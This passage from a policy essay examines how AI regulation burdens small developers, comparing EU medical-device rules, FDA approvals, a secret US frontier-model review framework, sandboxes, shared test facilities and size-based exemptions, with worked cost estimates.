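The EU's medical device reform is a closer comparison. Since May 2021, software used for diagnosis or treatment has been placed in at least the second-lowest risk class, which means a notified body must assess it. Many makers had previously assessed such software themselves. There were too few notified bodies for the work, and in 2023 legislators extended the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Companies with products already on the market could keep selling them under the old rules, while newcomers had to pass the new procedure first. The extension kept devices available to patients, but it also protected established companies from new competitors. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market could have the same effect.

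In the United States, small companies do get devices through FDA review. They made up 51% of 510(k) applicants and 81% of De Novo applicants in fiscal 2025. AI devices also come from many companies. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026 from 559 groups of manufacturers, an average of fewer than three each. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) counts 30,886 devices of all kinds from 7,290 applicants in radiology, cardiology and neurology, or about four each. This comparison is only weak evidence that AI devices are no more concentrated among a few companies than other devices are, because older types of device have had decades longer to accumulate and an average can hide a few very large companies.

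These figures also leave out companies that never applied. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) interviews people who run AI start-ups. One founder said her company moved away from AI products that she believed could save lives, partly because of the cost of FDA approval and the difficulty of producing the evidence. It chose a more profitable business that she considered less useful. Several founders complained that the FDA had no standard process for AI products, and some looked for loopholes. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a costly and unclear procedure can push firms towards products that nobody checks.

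Other barriers may matter more. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the FDA's rules for monitoring and updating AI concentrate the market. PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Rules Shift Risk From Regulators to Hospitals* suggests that control of health data and of the software hospitals already use could be more important than those rules. A free FDA review won't help the nodule marker's maker much if it can't get X-rays for training or connect its product to a hospital's records.

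### Small developers and the secret framework

Firms can't budget for evaluation if they can't see the rules. In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government had previewed the framework with selected technology companies but had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to work without knowing the rules.

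The framework is voluntary and covers only the most capable models, so most small developers will never need it. But those close to the threshold are at a disadvantage. A large laboratory that knows the deadlines and the form of the tests can plan a release around them, while a smaller rival might finish its model before learning that the government wants access to it for 30 days.

### Less paperwork for smaller companies

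The original AI Act let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. For the July 2026 amendments, the European Commission proposed extending this option to all small and medium-sized firms and promised guidelines on which parts they could simplify.

Quality management is a sensible place to save money because it is a small firm's largest expense. Based on the study's figures, the guidelines should probably concentrate on upkeep. If simpler rules halved the cost of setting up the system, a firm would save €40,000 to €80,000 once. If the rules allowed a half-time employee to maintain the system instead of a full-time one, the firm would save €31,200 a year, or €156,000 over five years. A firm of eight people can probably keep track of its own decisions without elaborate procedures. But it still has to test whether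 its product works, and simpler quality management doesn't reduce the cost of those tests.

The amendments also extend several of the Act's concessions to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees. The aim is to stop a growing firm from losing all its help when it hires its 250th employee. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the extension. The case for relief is much weaker for a company with 700 employees than for a firm of ten, because the larger company can usually afford a compliance officer, and the bill in the example would be 0.25% of €100 million in revenue.

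The expected savings for small mid-caps are tiny. Niestadt gives the Commission's estimate as €2.5 million a year for all of them together, out of as much as €429.5 million for the whole proposal. More than half of that total would have come from relaxing a duty to train staff about AI, which has little to do with testing products, and most of the rest from delaying the high-risk requirements.

### Supervised testing in a sandbox

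A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a product for a limited time under an authority's supervision, before the product goes on sale. The AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes and to give small firms and start-ups priority. The main benefit for the home-care assistant's provider would be free advice from the officials who interpret the rules.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that many firms will find regulatory sandboxes attractive. A sandbox can't relax the Act's requirements, and a firm that completes one gets no presumption of conformity. Firms may also worry about revealing trade secrets. If the 27 member states interpret the Act differently, firms may seek out the most lenient sandbox.

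Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, where Britain's regulator introduced them in 2016. Studies have found that investment in financial start-ups tends to rise where regulators offer sandboxes, but evidence on whether sandboxes increase competition is mixed. They also take a lot of officials' time and help only the firms that get in. If a sandbox has room for 20 firms a year and 400 need advice, the authority could help more of them by publishing what the first 20 learned.

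### Sharing tests and evidence

Public test facilities let many firms share the fixed costs of evaluation. Suppose an authority spends €50,000 on a test set of 1,000 photographs of medicine labels with checked answers. If 50 firms use it, the cost is €1,000 per firm. The EU already helps fund facilities that test AI for health care, manufacturing, farming and cities.

Sharing works best when products are alike. A common set of labels would suit every product that reads labels, but the home-care assistant's provider would still need its own test of the ordering tool. The authority would also have to keep the photographs private and replace them regularly. If the facility has a long queue, the wages a small firm pays while it waits may cancel out what it saves on testing.

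A small provider can also reuse evidence from the company that supplies its model. Renda and colleagues thought it would be cheaper for a developer to certify its system once than for every buyer to certify it separately. China similarly lets an app built on a filed model register locally. The supplier can reasonably provide documents about training data, known weaknesses and resistance to common attacks, and the provider can then spend its money on evaluating what it added.

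This saves less if the provider changes the model. Renda and colleagues expected that when a buyer retrains a system on its own data, a notified body would want to see both the original training data and the buyer's. Even without retraining, the provider has to test the finished product.

### Should small firms be exempt?

An exemption is the cheapest remedy for the firm and the simplest for officials, and for some products it may do little harm. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied what happened when American regulators relaxed the rules for certain types of medical device. In one case, the change helped bring about a breakthrough in soft contact lenses, with a patent valued at $930 million. But these were mature, low-risk products, and relaxing the rules also removed the legal protection that FDA clearance had given their makers. The makers then had more reason to fear lawsuits,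 which can cost a device company up to 3.8% of its yearly revenue. That fear is a weaker deterrent for a small firm whose assets would not cover the damages.

An exemption from review also relies on someone noticing harm after the sale. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) describes a plan to let some AI devices onto the American market without review. The article cites a 2024 government report in which the FDA recognised that its monitoring of products on sale was inadequate. Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI, called the monitoring of AI at the FDA and in hospitals "woefully insufficient".

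The main objection to exempting small firms is that a firm's size is a poor guide to how much harm its product can do, because a few people can make software that reaches many. Suppose two companies each sell a home-care assistant to 50,000 users, who each ask two questions a day. One company has 5,000 employees and has shown that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers is dangerous, so its users get fewer than ten dangerous answers a day. The other has eight employees and is exempt, and 1 in 1,000 of its answers is dangerous. Its users, who are unlikely to know how few people it employs, get 100 dangerous answers a day.

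Regulators could instead base the exemption on the product, exempting a program that sorts holiday photographs, whoever makes it, but not one that orders medicines. For products in between, the evidence required could grow with the number of users. The eight-person company might start with 500 users after the shorter test of 3,000 trials, and have a pharmacist check the answers before users see them. It would pay for the 30,000 trials once it had enough customers to afford them. This would turn part of a fixed cost into one that grows with sales. But checking 1,000 answers a day at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours of pharmacists' time, which would cost about €1,700 a day at €50 an hour. The company would need to start with far fewer than 500 users, or limit the checks to the answers most likely to cause harm.
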